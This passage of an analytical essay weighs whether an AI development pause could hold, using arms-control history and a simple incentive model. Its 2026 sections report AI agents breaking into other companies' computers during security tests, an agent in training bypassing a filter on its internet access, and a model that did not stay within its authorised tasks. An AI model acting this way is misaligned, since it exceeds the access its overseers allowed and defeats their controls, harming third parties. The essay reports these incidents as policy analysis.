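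The treaty held for thirty years between states that were aiming thousands of warheads at each other. This makes it a better precedent for an AI pause than any reactor closure, but it has two weaknesses. First, missile defences did not work well. The American site in North Dakota became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it down. Second, the rivals kept competing where they were allowed to, adding thousands of warheads during the 1970s by fitting several to each missile.

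The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left in June 2002. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) explains that the American government was worried about long-range missiles from North Korea and Iran, which had never been parties to the treaty. An agreement the United States had made with the Soviet Union now limited how it could deal with other rivals.

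| Case | Expected gain from going ahead | What a rival could detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Large for Truman, small for his scientific advisers | A test, but little before it | Both sides built it |
| Biological weapons | Small for Washington, large for Moscow | Very little | The United States stopped; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Missile defence | Small, since more missiles could defeat it | Radars and launch sites | Limits held for thirty years |

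### What made limits hold

The three cases fit a wider record. Scharre and Lamberth surveyed attempts to restrict weapons from ancient India to the present, including many that failed. They call arms control "the exception rather than the rule" and find that a weapon's military value matters most. States give up weapons more readily when they see them as horrible and not very useful. They seldom give up a weapon that provides a decisive advantage, however horrible it is, which is why some states keep nuclear weapons while most armies avoid poison gas.

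States are also more likely to keep to a limit if only a few of them have to agree, and if the rule is simple enough for everyone to see when someone breaks it. Before and after the First World War, governments tried to make submarines warn merchant ships before sinking them. Surfacing to give the warning exposed a submarine to ramming and gunfire, so captains had a strong incentive to attack unseen, and the rule collapsed in both world wars. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that a complete ban on submarines would have had a better chance.

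Each side must also be able to see whether the other is complying, though this does not always require formal inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the relative size of five navies without providing for inspection, perhaps because nobody could easily hide a battleship under construction. The five powers were serious rivals and Japan resented its lower quota, but the limits lasted fourteen years, until Japan refused to renew them. For someone who wants a three-year pause, this is among the most encouraging cases in the survey, though the treaty capped the fleets and did not stop the navies from improving aircraft and submarines.

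States keep arms agreements because they expect retaliation if they break them. Germany used poison gas in the Second World War to murder defenceless people, but not against armies that could use gas in return. Whether a limit is legally binding seems to matter little. Scharre and Lamberth list three cases of restraint without a formal agreement (sawback bayonets, anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs) and rate all of them successful. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an unspoken understanding that failed would have left no document for anyone to find.

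Their survey covers military uses of AI, and they consider banning them all infeasible. "No AI" is a much vaguer rule than "no gas". Software is also hard to inspect, because a state could install a forbidden version as soon as inspectors left. They see more promise in monitoring chips and large computing centres, as long as a few suppliers control chip production. But they warn that export controls can push targeted countries to build their own chip industries.

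*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reaches a somewhat more hopeful conclusion about limits on AI development that needs a great deal of computation. The strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, though undetected cheating would not appear in the record. The paper argues that, with enough preparation, the main problems of verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The need for preparation is the biggest difficulty for a pause, because the earlier, weaker nuclear systems had serious failures before governments improved them. The author did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI.

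### The pauses of 2026

AI companies had reason to worry about rivals before any of them paused. In February 2026 Anthropic came close to putting the sceptic's objection in writing when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had pledged in the policy to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

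Several pauses still followed that summer. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents taking part in a security test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then halted, for two weeks, the training that prepares its newest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

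OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after the hold on its largest run ended. On 20 September an agent in training bypassed a filter meant to limit its internet access. The company then announced a broader pause, covering other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

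Its competitors did not stop with it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

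### Proposals to slow down together

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

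Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI promised to match it. Neither company promised to slow down on its own. The model would predict both choices, because an evaluator is a small burden on a company and raises *q*, the chance that rivals would learn of a broken promise, while a company that slowed down alone would bear all the losses from doing so. Evaluators could make a later agreement on pace easier to trust, but rivals who agree to limit their output may violate competition law unless a government approves the arrangement.

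The American government showed little interest in imposing a slowdown. CBS News reported that President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, described in the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee in each company. These measures might help expose dangerous work, but they are voluntary, and no court can enforce the accord. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, so *c* is uncertain and probably small.

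Talks between the United States and China went a little further than before. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Axios covered the announcement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The reporting channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either side builds or let either inspect the other's computing centres.

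Scharre and Lamberth's history suggests that such meetings require patience. The leading military powers discussed arms control in seventeen years between 1874 and 1938, and many of the meetings produced nothing lasting. Grace makes the more hopeful point that if the United States would accept limits but fears that China would race ahead, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, and vice versa. But each government would have to believe that the other's offer was sincere, and Sakharov's recollection of how Soviet leaders would have interpreted American restraint suggests that it easily might not.

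### What a pause by one company tests

The pauses of 2026 refute the strongest version of the objection, that competition makes it impossible for an AI company to stop at all. OpenAI halted important work more than once within three months while well-funded rivals continued. It gave up some time in a market where new models appear every few weeks.

How much a company loses by pausing depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a two-week pause uses up about a seventh of that lead, and the company stays in front. A three-year pause is twelve times as long as the lead. A company's willingness to pause for two weeks is therefore weak evidence that it would pause for three years.

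The companies also had their own reasons to stop. An agent that breaks into other firms' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers. Going ahead may then harm the developer, so *g* can be negative for a few weeks whatever competitors do. It becomes positive again once the developer thinks it has fixed the fault. These pauses resemble a carmaker's recall more than a treaty between rivals.

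The pauses also did not test whether outsiders could detect violations, since outsiders relied largely on each company's announcements. Competitors had no agreement to break, so their new models were not violations. The overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses does not show coordination, since each company was responding to its own incidents.

A harder test would be whether a company kept to a pause because it had promised to, even though its safeguards worked by its own standards and it saw a competitor about to overtake it. Anthropic's February 2026 policy does not commit the company to keeping a pause in that situation.
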